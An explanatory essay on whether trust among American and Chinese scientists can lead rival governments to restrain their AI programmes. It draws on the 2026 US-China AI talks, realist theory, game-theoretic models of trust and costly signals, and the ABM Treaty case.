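# Can trust among scientists lead rival governments to restrain their AI programmes?

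## How contact among scientists is supposed to reach state decisions

Scientists in rival countries often meet at conferences and read each other's papers, and some train in the same laboratories or become friends. American and Soviet physicists kept up such ties through much of the Cold War, and American and Chinese researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) do so today. One tradition in arms control holds that if the experts on both sides trust each other, their leaders can learn that the rival would also rather avoid a dangerous race, which makes it safer to slow down. Realists, who explain what states do by power and insecurity, reply that goodwill among people who cannot bind a state is not reliable evidence of its intentions, because a government planning to cheat can encourage that goodwill as easily as an honest one.

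The dispute has become a practical one for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. The people who might carry trust between them include staff at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, and at government AI evaluators, the state bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and failures. For the hope to come true, trust carried by either group would have to lead to restraint. Restraint is a government's choice to forgo, delay, limit or open to inspection something it could do to gain on a rival. Examples include postponing a large training run, keeping AI out of some military role and letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. A government is not restraining itself if it lacks the chips for a bigger model, because it has no choice to make, or if it stops its rival from buying chips.

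Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials. Track II talks involve only private experts, such as academics, retired officials and company researchers. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and private experts. Officials can commit their governments but usually speak from instructions. Private experts don't speak for their governments, so they can suggest an idea and soon drop it, and nobody has to treat what they say as policy. Private bodies often organise the unofficial meetings. For example, the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR) in New York runs Track II dialogues as one of its standing programmes, according to the page for its *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

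### Six links

For a friendship between two scientists to end in restraint by two states, a good deal has to go right in order.

1. Experts from the two sides meet. Visa refusals, secrecy rules or a nervous employer can keep at home exactly the people who know most.
2. They come to trust one another. Meetings that are rare or scripted produce politeness, which is easy to mistake for trust.
3. They learn something true about the other side. A sincere scientist can pass on a falsehood in good faith if the scientist's own government has hidden the truth.
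4. They reach their own leaders. Advice that arrives after the decision, or stops with an official who has no authority, changes nothing.
5. The leaders act. A leader can believe every word of the advice and still prefer to race, because winning looks possible or holding back looks weak at home.
6. The rival notices and believes it. A training run that never started leaves little for anyone to see, and a suspicious rival may assume that it went ahead in secret.

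Much depends on the fourth link, access, which is an expert's ability to get advice to someone with authority over a decision before that decision is made. An expert who is famous, or who sits on an advisory board that meets twice a year, may still lack it.

Because the chain has six links, it can fail even if each link is likely to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an 80% chance of holding and that they fail independently. The whole chain then has about a 26% chance of holding. If each link's chance is 90%, the chain's is about 53%. These figures cover only one side. Mutual restraint needs leaders in both capitals to act, and each to believe the other.

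The links are not really independent. A government that already wants an agreement will issue the visas, send its better people and read their reports, so the links tend to hold or fail together. When the political mood is good, success is therefore likelier than multiplying the probabilities of each link suggests. But if contact flourishes just when leaders have decided to get along, it will appear alongside restraint even where the scientists contributed nothing. A convincing case therefore has to show that someone in authority learned something from the experts and decided differently because of it.

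Official talks enter at the fifth link. They can grow out of years of unofficial contact, or leaders can order them without involving any scientists. The United States and China held more official discussion of AI in 2026 than in any earlier year, so it is a good year to examine.

### The official talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments had met on AI in Geneva in 2024. A new round of diplomacy began with Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry, within a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". China adopted nearly the same phrase. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals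 and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

The May summit set a general direction on AI more than it produced a decision. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. Specialists at DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford, were less positive. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, they treated the promise of the newly announced consultation channels as uncertain.

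By July the two sides were planning a dialogue on AI itself. Asia Times (2026) reported that managing the risks of frontier models and protecting intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi Jinping came to Washington in September. It also reported that, according to Chinese state media and commentators, Washington wanted to talk because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. This put the sixth link under strain before either side had restrained anything, because an invitation that Washington may have meant as prudence looked like weakness to part of its audience.

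The first exchange took place the weekend before Xi's visit, during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead on trade, headed the Chinese delegation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke for the American side and afterwards called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

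The leaders then met in Washington between 23 and 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), listed AI seventh. Under that entry, the governments agreed to set up a China–US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

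The American version was the same in substance but worded differently. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after the term that Trump now prefers. Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel in the talks before the summit. Some observers likened this channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it. The Associated Press judged in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, while some experts thought the working groups were worth having because they might stop problems from escalating.

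One explanation for the lack of detail appears in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two governments would take up specifics in November. The account suggested that these might include a shared grading of AI risks, including what counts as a "major" one, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if a government failed to report. It had also interviewed a former OpenAI engineer and core participants in the unofficial US–China Track II talks. An outlet close to the Chinese state therefore does listen to people from those talks, but the article offers no evidence on whether He Lifeng's delegation listened to any of them.

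Bessent gave the American agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the same National Committee that runs Track II dialogues. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, and he described the incident channel as a direct way to alert each other. The aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. Scientists would have most to offer on pre-release testing, which is the daily work of government evaluators and of safety teams at the labs. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list testing or the other areas of work.

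Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they talked for an hour and were conspicuously warm with each other, but that their disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. They disagreed publicly about rules for AI. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump objected that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). But he also told NBC News that he and Xi thought some guardrails, at least minimal ones, would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant,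 he said they had not got into definitions (Reuters, carried in B.T., *Trump*, 2026).

The next day Bessent announced a firmer commitment, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But the scope of the promise varies in his remarks, as quoted in the Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point he says it covers "any military decisions", which would include a single drone choosing a target. A little later he says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would not restrict most battlefield uses of AI.

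### The missing November round

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place and, if it did, who attended. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it. A week later, after the Shenzhen meeting, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary on what the dialogue should take up next, still described the round as set for November. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' hour together as the promised exchange, though neither has been reported as doing so. By contrast, China's commerce ministry gave the date (13 November) and format (a video conference) of the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which came out of the same run of summits.

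Public statements about the incident channel also leave open who will staff it, what counts as a reportable incident and what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Staffing affects that risk. A duty officer at a treasury can pass on a message that a model has escaped its test environment, but judging whether the message is plausible takes someone who has tested such models and, preferably, knows their counterpart in the other country.

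Treasury and trade officials have led the talks so far. Neither the commerce spokesman, in the briefing that Global Times reported, nor China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named any scientist or evaluator as taking part. Having these officials in charge probably helps the talks in one way, since Bessent and He Lifeng have their leaders' attention and most science officials do not. But it adds a step for experts, who must now get their advice to a finance ministry. It also means that AI is negotiated alongside tariffs, so either side can trade it away or walk out over something unrelated.

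### Which outcomes count as restraint

Nearly everything agreed in 2026 was an agreement to talk, including the May understandings, the September exchange, the AI Dialogue and the planned exchange on testing methods. None of these obliges either government to forgo, delay or limit anything. The military memorandum was a promise to finish a document. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry's spokesman also describes the dialogue as a way to maintain communication, with the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

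The incident channel could become more than talk if it required each government to report its own accidents promptly, including embarrassing ones that revealed what its models can do. A government that did this would be opening something to inspection to its own disadvantage. The version that Yuyuan Tantian sketched, with deadlines and consequences for silence, would come close. For now the channel is only a way to communicate, because the version agreed in September has no public threshold for reporting and no public duty to report.

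Only the understanding on humans in military decisions takes the form of restraint, because it names something that both armed forces would forgo. Its significance is hard to judge because the account comes from one American official in a television interview, who described its scope inconsistently and mentioned no way of checking compliance. It may also have changed neither military's plans, if neither meant to hand such decisions to a machine. For now, it is best treated as declared restraint that nobody outside the two governments can confirm.

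Trump rejected global rules, which are one form of restraint, but left room for bilateral arrangements. AsiaOne also reported that, in the same week as the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. That measure may slow AI development in China, but it restrains a rival rather than the United States itself, and Bessent defended the wider policy by arguing that American labs needed to keep their lead.

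## The realist case that scientists' goodwill is cheap talk

Most of what the United States and China agreed to in 2026 was further talks. Realists doubt that such talks change what rival governments do, even if nobody taking part is lying.

### Why realists expect mistrust to last

John Mearsheimer, a University of Chicago political scientist and one of the best-known realists, started from five assumptions in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994): no authority stands above states, every state has some capacity to hurt the others, no state can be certain what another intends, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He allowed that a given state may be "reliably benign", but held that its rivals could never be sure of it, because aggression has many possible causes and intentions "can change quickly". Governments also have reasons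 to hide their real aims.

In the article, Mearsheimer argued that institutions such as NATO and the European Community have minimal influence on how states behave. It was not about scientists, but if bodies with treaties, staff and budgets barely influence states, people who meet at conferences should influence them even less. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still treats competition among great powers as endemic, and a summary in India's World quotes the article as saying that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

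Sebastian Rosato went further in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on the article, applies this argument to the two countries and warns of spirals in which each arms because it cannot be confident about the other. If Rosato is right, even a rival's actions reveal little about its intentions, and its scientists' opinions presumably reveal less. Other scholars dispute this, including Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), who replied to Rosato in the same journal in *Correspondence*.

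Robert Jervis (1978) showed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that mistrust can be harmful even when no state is aggressive, because the steps a state takes to protect itself often make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, for example, but that navy threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. Two states can both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and still arm, because each fears that the other will. Officials may not even consider restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, which compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, Russia built alone or both built, but left out the possibility that neither would.

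### How much trust is enough

Realists are right that a government can't be certain of a rival's intentions, but it may not need certainty to choose restraint. A simple game shows how much trust restraint requires. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. A security-seeking state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting its rival's restraint by racing, while an aggressive state prefers the reverse. Neither knows which type the other is. The payoffs below are illustrative.

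| Outcome for the state | Security-seeking | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| It races while the rival restrains | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The set-up follows a model by Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust between states. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version in which each of the security-seeking state's payoffs is 1 lower than here.

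An aggressive state always races, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival restrains and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. A security-seeking state's choice depends on its trust, meaning the probability *p* that it assigns to the rival also being security-seeking. Suppose, generously, that a security-seeking rival would restrain. The expected payoffs are then:

- Restrain: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
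- Race: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good for a state as racing when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, so its trust *p* must be at least 1/2. A state that starts with a trust of 0.4 expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races. If the rival is also security-seeking and has the same doubts, it races too, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had shown restraint.

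The threshold is far below certainty, so a state with a trust of 0.6 would do better to restrain even if Mearsheimer is right that states are never sure of each other. Yoder and Haynes make a related criticism of offensive realism, the view that states should assume the worst of each other. They point out that rational states cannot simply ignore informative evidence about a rival, though they think the theory may still describe how real leaders behave. Realists have a stronger case against scientific contact if they grant that moderate trust would be enough but deny that scientists can supply it.

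The threshold also depends on how much a state would lose by restraining alone. Jervis thought fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If the payoff for restraining while the rival races falls from 0 to −4, the trust required rises from 1/2 to 5/6. If that payoff instead rises to 0.5, the trust required falls to 1/3, and a state with a trust of 0.4 restrains even though it trusts its rival no more than before.

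Americans had a version of this argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had a large enough safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. A government that expects whichever country first builds very powerful AI to dominate the rest is in the supporters' position, and will demand a great deal of trust before it slows down.

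### Why a friendly message changes nothing

Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that binds no one and that the receiver cannot check. Game theorists use a narrower definition. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a cheap-talk game in its glossary as one in which the players' preferences do not depend directly on the signals. When a government says that it would rather not race, every payoff stays the same.

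Suppose that one state can send such a message before the two choose. The receiver is security-seeking, the sender knows this, and the receiver's trust is 0.4. If the receiver believes the message, it will restrain. A security-seeking sender then gets 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. An aggressive sender gets 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3. Both types therefore send the message. Since it was certain to arrive whichever type the sender was, Bayes' rule leaves the receiver's trust where it started:

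0.4 × 1 ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4

So the receiver races. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, because the message does not depend on the sender's type and the receiver ignores it. This hurts an honest government, because a dishonest one could copy any true message it sends.

Costless statements can shift beliefs in some games. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a better-informed sender whose message guides a receiver's action, which affects them both. In equilibrium the sender reports only roughly where the truth lies, but the report can be more precise when the two parties' preferences are closer. In the trust game the message conveys nothing because both types of sender want the receiver to do the same thing. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) presents a crisis-bargaining model in which costless statements can shift beliefs.

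### What a costly signal has to do

The usual remedy for cheap talk is a costly signal, a statement or action that brings the sender a loss, now or later, that an insincere sender would avoid. Expense alone is not enough, because the aggressive state has more to gain from being believed and will pay any price that the security-seeking state would. Suppose that any state can make its message believed by paying a fixed price, such as the bill for a lavish summit on AI safety. If the price is below 2, both types pay it. If it is between 2 and 3, only the aggressive type finds it worth paying, so the summit would be evidence of bad intentions. Above 3, neither type pays.

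To separate the types, a step must make the security-seeking state lose at most 2 and the aggressive state lose at least 3. That is possible when the thing given up is worth more to an aggressor. Scrapping a weapon useful only for attack, for instance, is a small loss to a country that never meant to attack. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, stated more generally that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are willing to take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

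In Kydd's model, restraint itself is the signal. Two states play two rounds, and each learns something about the other from the first. The stakes in that round have to be high enough that an aggressor will exploit its rival rather than fake cooperation, but low enough that a security-seeking state will risk cooperating. Realists call this a "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that such conditions often arise. Kydd replied that suitable stakes always exist in the model, however little the two states trust each other at first.

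The payoffs in the table show how demanding this can be. Suppose both states start with a trust of 0.4, and that payoffs are some multiple of the table's amounts in the first round and the full amounts in the second. An aggressive state that fakes restraint in the first round gives up an amount equal to the multiple, whatever its rival does. In return, it has a 40% chance of facing a security-seeking state that it can exploit in the second round for a gain of 3. That chance is worth 1.2 on average, so the aggressive state will fake restraint unless the multiple is at least 1.2. To fully expose aggressors, the first round would therefore need higher stakes than the second, even though it was meant to be a trial for it.

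This result is sensitive to the assumed gains from exploitation. With the smaller gains that Yoder and Haynes assume, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.8. A trial below the minimum can still be informative if aggressors fake restraint only some of the time.

Yoder and Haynes also tested Kydd's model in a laboratory at Purdue University, with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. Each player was assigned a type and told the probability that the other player was benign. The pairs then played two rounds for small sums of money. As Kydd predicted, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes. But when players had only a one-in-three chance of facing a benign partner, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Low initial trust therefore reduced cooperation more than the theory predicts. Players could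 not talk to each other, so the experiment tested reassurance through actions and cannot show whether conversation would have helped.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways states can make their signals costly, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by classifying costs according to when the state incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct.

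| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that voters would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk | Now | No | The expense of moving troops |
| Instalment | Later | No | Upkeep of a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that a third party returns |

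Most real signals combine several of these types of cost. For example, building a nuclear base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost, while running it is an instalment cost, which Quek put at around $260 million a year for a base in NATO. In Quek's experiments, sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low.

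Most of this theory concerns threats, where a state has to show that it would fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts it to promises about AI, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The hard case is when AI has given the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way by every means indefinitely. Restraint here means a promise about how a country would use its AI, which is narrower than slowing a programme down or opening it to inspection. In the paper's model, a frightened rival's alternative to trusting America is a preventive war.

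Sunk and instalment costs work poorly as signals in that model, for the same reason that the lavish summit failed. Both types of state incur them whatever they do later, and the aggressive type gains more by avoiding a war that would stop it. Patell and Guest prove that no sunk cost can separate the two types, because any cost high enough to deter an aggressive state would also deter a restrained one.

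Tied hands and reducible costs can work by changing what an aggressive state does, even if they don't reveal that it is aggressive. Suppose, in the trust game, that a state which promises restraint and then races incurs a penalty. The security-seeking state keeps its promise and avoids the penalty. The aggressive state gets 3 if it keeps its promise and 4 minus the penalty if it breaks it, so it keeps its promise if the penalty is above 1. It still sends the friendly message, and the receiver's trust is still 0.4, but the receiver can now restrain itself safely because either type of sender would do the same. Patell and Guest also find that both types promise restraint and keep their word if the penalty at least matches the gain from exploitation. In their model, tied hands separate the types only if we also assume that an aggressive state would rather fight a war now than leave its advantage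 unused.

It is hard to find a penalty that a powerful government could not escape. The understanding between Trump and Xi about keeping humans in military decisions is public, which constrains them a little, but its scope is vague enough that either could deny having broken it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit from it.

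A government could back its promise with a deposit, which would not depend on voters to enforce it. One speculative proposal is for the United States to keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. The people who proposed this think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like it today.

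### When power or leaders change

Even a sincere promise can fail to reassure a rival, because the government that made it may later want to break it. This is called the commitment problem, and Patell and Guest identify two reasons why advanced AI could make it worse.

One, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that hurts today may not matter to a country whose wealth and military strength AI has multiplied. If the aggressive state's payoff for exploiting its rival rises from 4 to 40, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 1 to 37. The advantage might also be so large that other countries could no longer impose a penalty at all.

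Nobody knows whether AI will give any country that kind of advantage, and this uncertainty makes reassurance easier. If exploitation has a 10% chance of being worth 40 and a 90% chance of still being worth 4, its expected value is 7.6, so a penalty of 4.6 is enough. Patell and Guest likewise think that restraint is much more feasible when adversaries are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse it.

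The other difficulty, which they call the type-shift problem, is that a state that is benign now may not stay that way. Jervis raised this worry long ago, writing that leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path", however committed they are to the status quo. An American election can remove most of the officials whose intentions a Chinese scientist has spent years learning to read. Leaders who stay in office may also change their aims once domination looks achievable.

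In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds back from preventive war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm it would suffer from the war divided by the harm it would suffer from exploitation. If war would do it 10 units of harm and exploitation 100, it attacks when the chance is above 10%. The trust game has a similar weakness. Suppose that years of contact raise a state's trust in its rival from 0.4 to 0.6, but a security-seeking rival has a 20% chance of turning aggressive before the state chooses. The state's effective trust is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, just below the threshold, so it races.

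Jervis noted that inspection could calm immediate fears and give warning of trouble, but even a perfect system could not stop a state from becoming aggressive later. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make exploitation impossible, not just less attractive. One example is an AI system that reliably refuses to help design certain weapons, whoever asks. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals that dependable. The rival would also have to be sure that there was no other, secret system.

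### Why scientists are weaker messengers than governments

All these problems would arise even if presidents did the talking. Scientists are at a further disadvantage because they don't make the decision and face no penalty when their government breaks its word.

A researcher who tells a foreign colleague "my government would rather not race" may be reporting a hope, or the mood of one ministry. If the government races anyway, the researcher may lose a friend and some professional standing, but the government is no worse off. The researcher's embarrassment penalises the government only as much as its leaders care about it, and leaders ready to gamble on dominating a rival probably don't care much. A false assurance from an ambassador at least damages the government's credibility, but the government can disown a private expert.

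Some scientists take serious personal risks, for example by criticising their own country's weapons programme to foreigners. This is good evidence that they mean what they say, but much weaker evidence about their leaders' intentions, since leaders may ignore them or find it useful to let them travel.

Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but they still see value in diplomacy, including Track II talks. Long contact gives a rival some evidence, though noisy, about a government's priorities. Regular meetings can help to show whether a government's aims have changed, and they give the two sides somewhere to negotiate costly commitments. Patell and Guest conclude that diplomacy works best as a complement to those commitments.

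In the trust game, friendliness among the rival's scientists can raise a government's trust from 0.4 to the threshold of 0.5 only if it is at least 1.5 times as likely when the rival is security-seeking as when the rival is aggressive. Suppose visiting scientists seem friendly 90% of the time if they come from a security-seeking state and 80% of the time if they come from an aggressive one. Meeting friendly scientists would then raise trust only to about 0.43, and the government would still race. If the figure for aggressive states were 60%, trust would just reach 0.5.

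Realists have good reason to expect the two figures to be close, because an aggressive government gives up almost nothing by having friendly scientists. But this argument is about what scientists can reveal of their government's intentions, and it is much weaker when a scientist passes on a technical finding that the other side's experts can test for themselves.

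## The case that experts change what governments know and want

Realists argue that a rival can learn very little from friendly scientists. People who expect more from experts mostly start from the problem that governments often don't know what is in their own interest. A leader who has never considered whether a missile defence might provoke the other side, or whether an AI model might escape its operators, has no settled view for an adviser to confirm or contradict. If experts persuade that leader that a programme makes the leader's own country less safe, the government may restrain it even if its rival promises nothing.

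In the trust game, an aggressive state gets 4 from racing while its rival holds back, and a security-seeking state gets 2. If scientists convince an aggressive government that rushing ahead alone could well end in disaster, so that it now values such a lead at 2, it becomes security-seeking without the scientists having to reassure anybody abroad. But the rival can't see the change. If both governments have changed but each puts only a 40% chance on the other having done so, both will race. Advice at home can therefore produce restraint that benefits a state whatever its rival does, such as delaying a model's release to test it. For a pause that is dangerous to make alone, each government must also be confident enough that the other will hold back.

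### How experts come to matter

The best-known version of this argument is Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. It defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy aim. The causal beliefs distinguish such a community from an interest group. Haas wrote that if evidence undermined those beliefs, the community's members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would not.

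A whole profession is too broad to be an epistemic community. Economists don't form one, for example, but Keynesians might. AI researchers in general don't form one either, because they disagree about how dangerous advanced models are. The American and Chinese researchers who want governments to test models for loss of control come closer.

Experts have a chance to influence policy when leaders are uncertain. Officials often notice how little they understand only after a crisis, though a scientific finding that reaches the news can have the same effect. Uncertainty also weakens the usual influence of power politics, because leaders who can't tell what a policy will do can't tell which allies it will win them. According to Haas, leaders then need someone to explain how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they intervened in it, rather than guesses about other governments'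 intentions. Scientists are much better placed to provide such explanations than to vouch for their own leaders.

The experts then explain the problem's causes, point out effects on other policies and rule out options that they think can't work, which narrows the choice before any politician makes it. A government may also revise what it thinks it wants. Haas studied the political influence that experts gain from their consensus, without assuming that the consensus is right.

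Members of the expert community still have to bring a good explanation into government. They do this by taking posts in regulators and advisory bodies, briefing diplomats and drafting background papers. In these roles they help to prepare decisions, which goes further than having access to the people who make them.

Experts brought into government during a crisis can remain there after it ends. Agencies rarely re-examine old choices unless something goes wrong, and Haas thought that cooperation could continue even after a shift in the balance of power that first supported it. This partly answers the worry that new leaders will abandon their predecessors' promises, since they inherit the staff, the procedures and a working definition of the problem, although they can also dismiss the staff.

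Haas conceded much to sceptics. Leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already wanted, or to have someone to blame if it fails. When experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the outcome. Earlier studies of science advice in the United States had found only slight and passing influence. Learning does not always favour cooperation either. In talks on international commodity arrangements, the new consensus was that cooperating would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate collapsed.

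Experts can also push a government towards racing. The physicist Edward Teller was one of the best-informed advocates of the American hydrogen bomb. AI researchers who believe it is safest for their own country to lead could do the same today, influencing their government in the way Haas described.

### The ABM Treaty

The same special issue contains the leading case of expert influence on rival states, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union each gave up the option of defending its whole territory against nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. This was an odd form of restraint, because governments don't usually think of defence as something to give up.

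Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the treaty to the theory that both sides might be safer if neither had missile defences. If one side could shoot down most incoming warheads, the other would fear losing its power to retaliate and would build more missiles to compensate. Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A limited system copes better with weakened retaliation from a country that has just been hit than with a full attack, so each side would have more reason to fire first.

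The theory took shape in the late 1950s among American strategists, economists and physicists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The economist Thomas Schelling was among the most influential. Adler described the community as several factions that disagreed about much but shared opponents. Some of its members joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and during the 1960s their view of missile defence spread among American officials.

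They also made the argument to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both blocs held since 1957, and in a smaller Soviet–American study group. Soviet leaders were slower to accept it. When President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed it on Premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that they should limit offensive weapons instead. His government signed the treaty five years later.

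Adler inferred that the treaty grew from a community that formed in the United States before it became international. Americans worked out the theory, their government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and enough Soviets came to share it for a bargain to make sense. If he is right, Soviet experts needed to follow an argument about missiles, which they could check with their own arithmetic, but did not need to trust American motives.

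Both governments had other reasons to sign. By 1969 missile defence was so contentious in the United States that a Senate attempt to block the American system failed only on a tied vote. The historian James Cameron argued in *The Double Game* (2018) that President Nixon privately still believed in American superiority, but embraced arms control because Congress and the public would no longer support the alternative. The Soviet Union had reason to fear that American technology would soon outclass its own modest system around Moscow.

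The treaty could therefore attract people who wanted different things. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three aims that divide thinking on arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival) and says the treaty's supporters advanced all three. Schelling and his colleagues cared most about stability, and Cameron notes that the 1972 agreements fitted Schelling's vision well. But an official who did not care about Schelling's theory could still have wanted the treaty.

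### Influence or convenience

Some scholars think material pressure explains most of what others attribute to ideas. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth challenged a favourite example of those who emphasise ideas, the Soviet retreat from rivalry in the late 1980s. Many scholars credit this retreat to the "new thinking" that Mikhail Gorbachev took from reformist advisers, some of them scientists with friends in the West. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that the Soviet economy had been falling behind for years while carrying an enormous military burden, which they put at 15–20% of national output in the early 1980s. The country was also cut off from the international production networks through which Western firms shared costs and technology. In their view, these pressures did much more to change Soviet policy than earlier accounts had allowed, and the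 new ideas were largely a response to them. Leaders are probably more open to arguments against an arms race when they can no longer afford it.

Matthew Evangelista, who studied how Soviet arms policy was made, gives scientists a larger role. The disagreement is hard to settle because both sides would expect to see advisers recommend restraint and a leader choose it.

To tell whether experts influenced a policy or leaders merely found their advice convenient, Haas proposed that researchers compare countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, compare policy before and after the community arrived, and ask what else leaders could credibly have done. The details of a policy can also help. A government that only wants to save money would be expected to cut whatever costs most, while one that has accepted the experts' theory would be expected to cut whatever is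 harmful according to that theory, even if it is cheap or popular.

By that standard, the record of 1972 is mixed. Both governments gave up nationwide defences, as the theory recommended. But many of the same American experts had also urged a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, because they thought these missiles were at least as destabilising as the defences, and both governments went on deploying them. Leaders seem to have taken the part of the advice that suited them. This fits a modest version of the case for experts, in which they shape the form of restraint once leaders want it for other reasons. Haas himself made a similar point when he wrote that networks of experts influence the form of policy choices, while the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow the experts' preferences.

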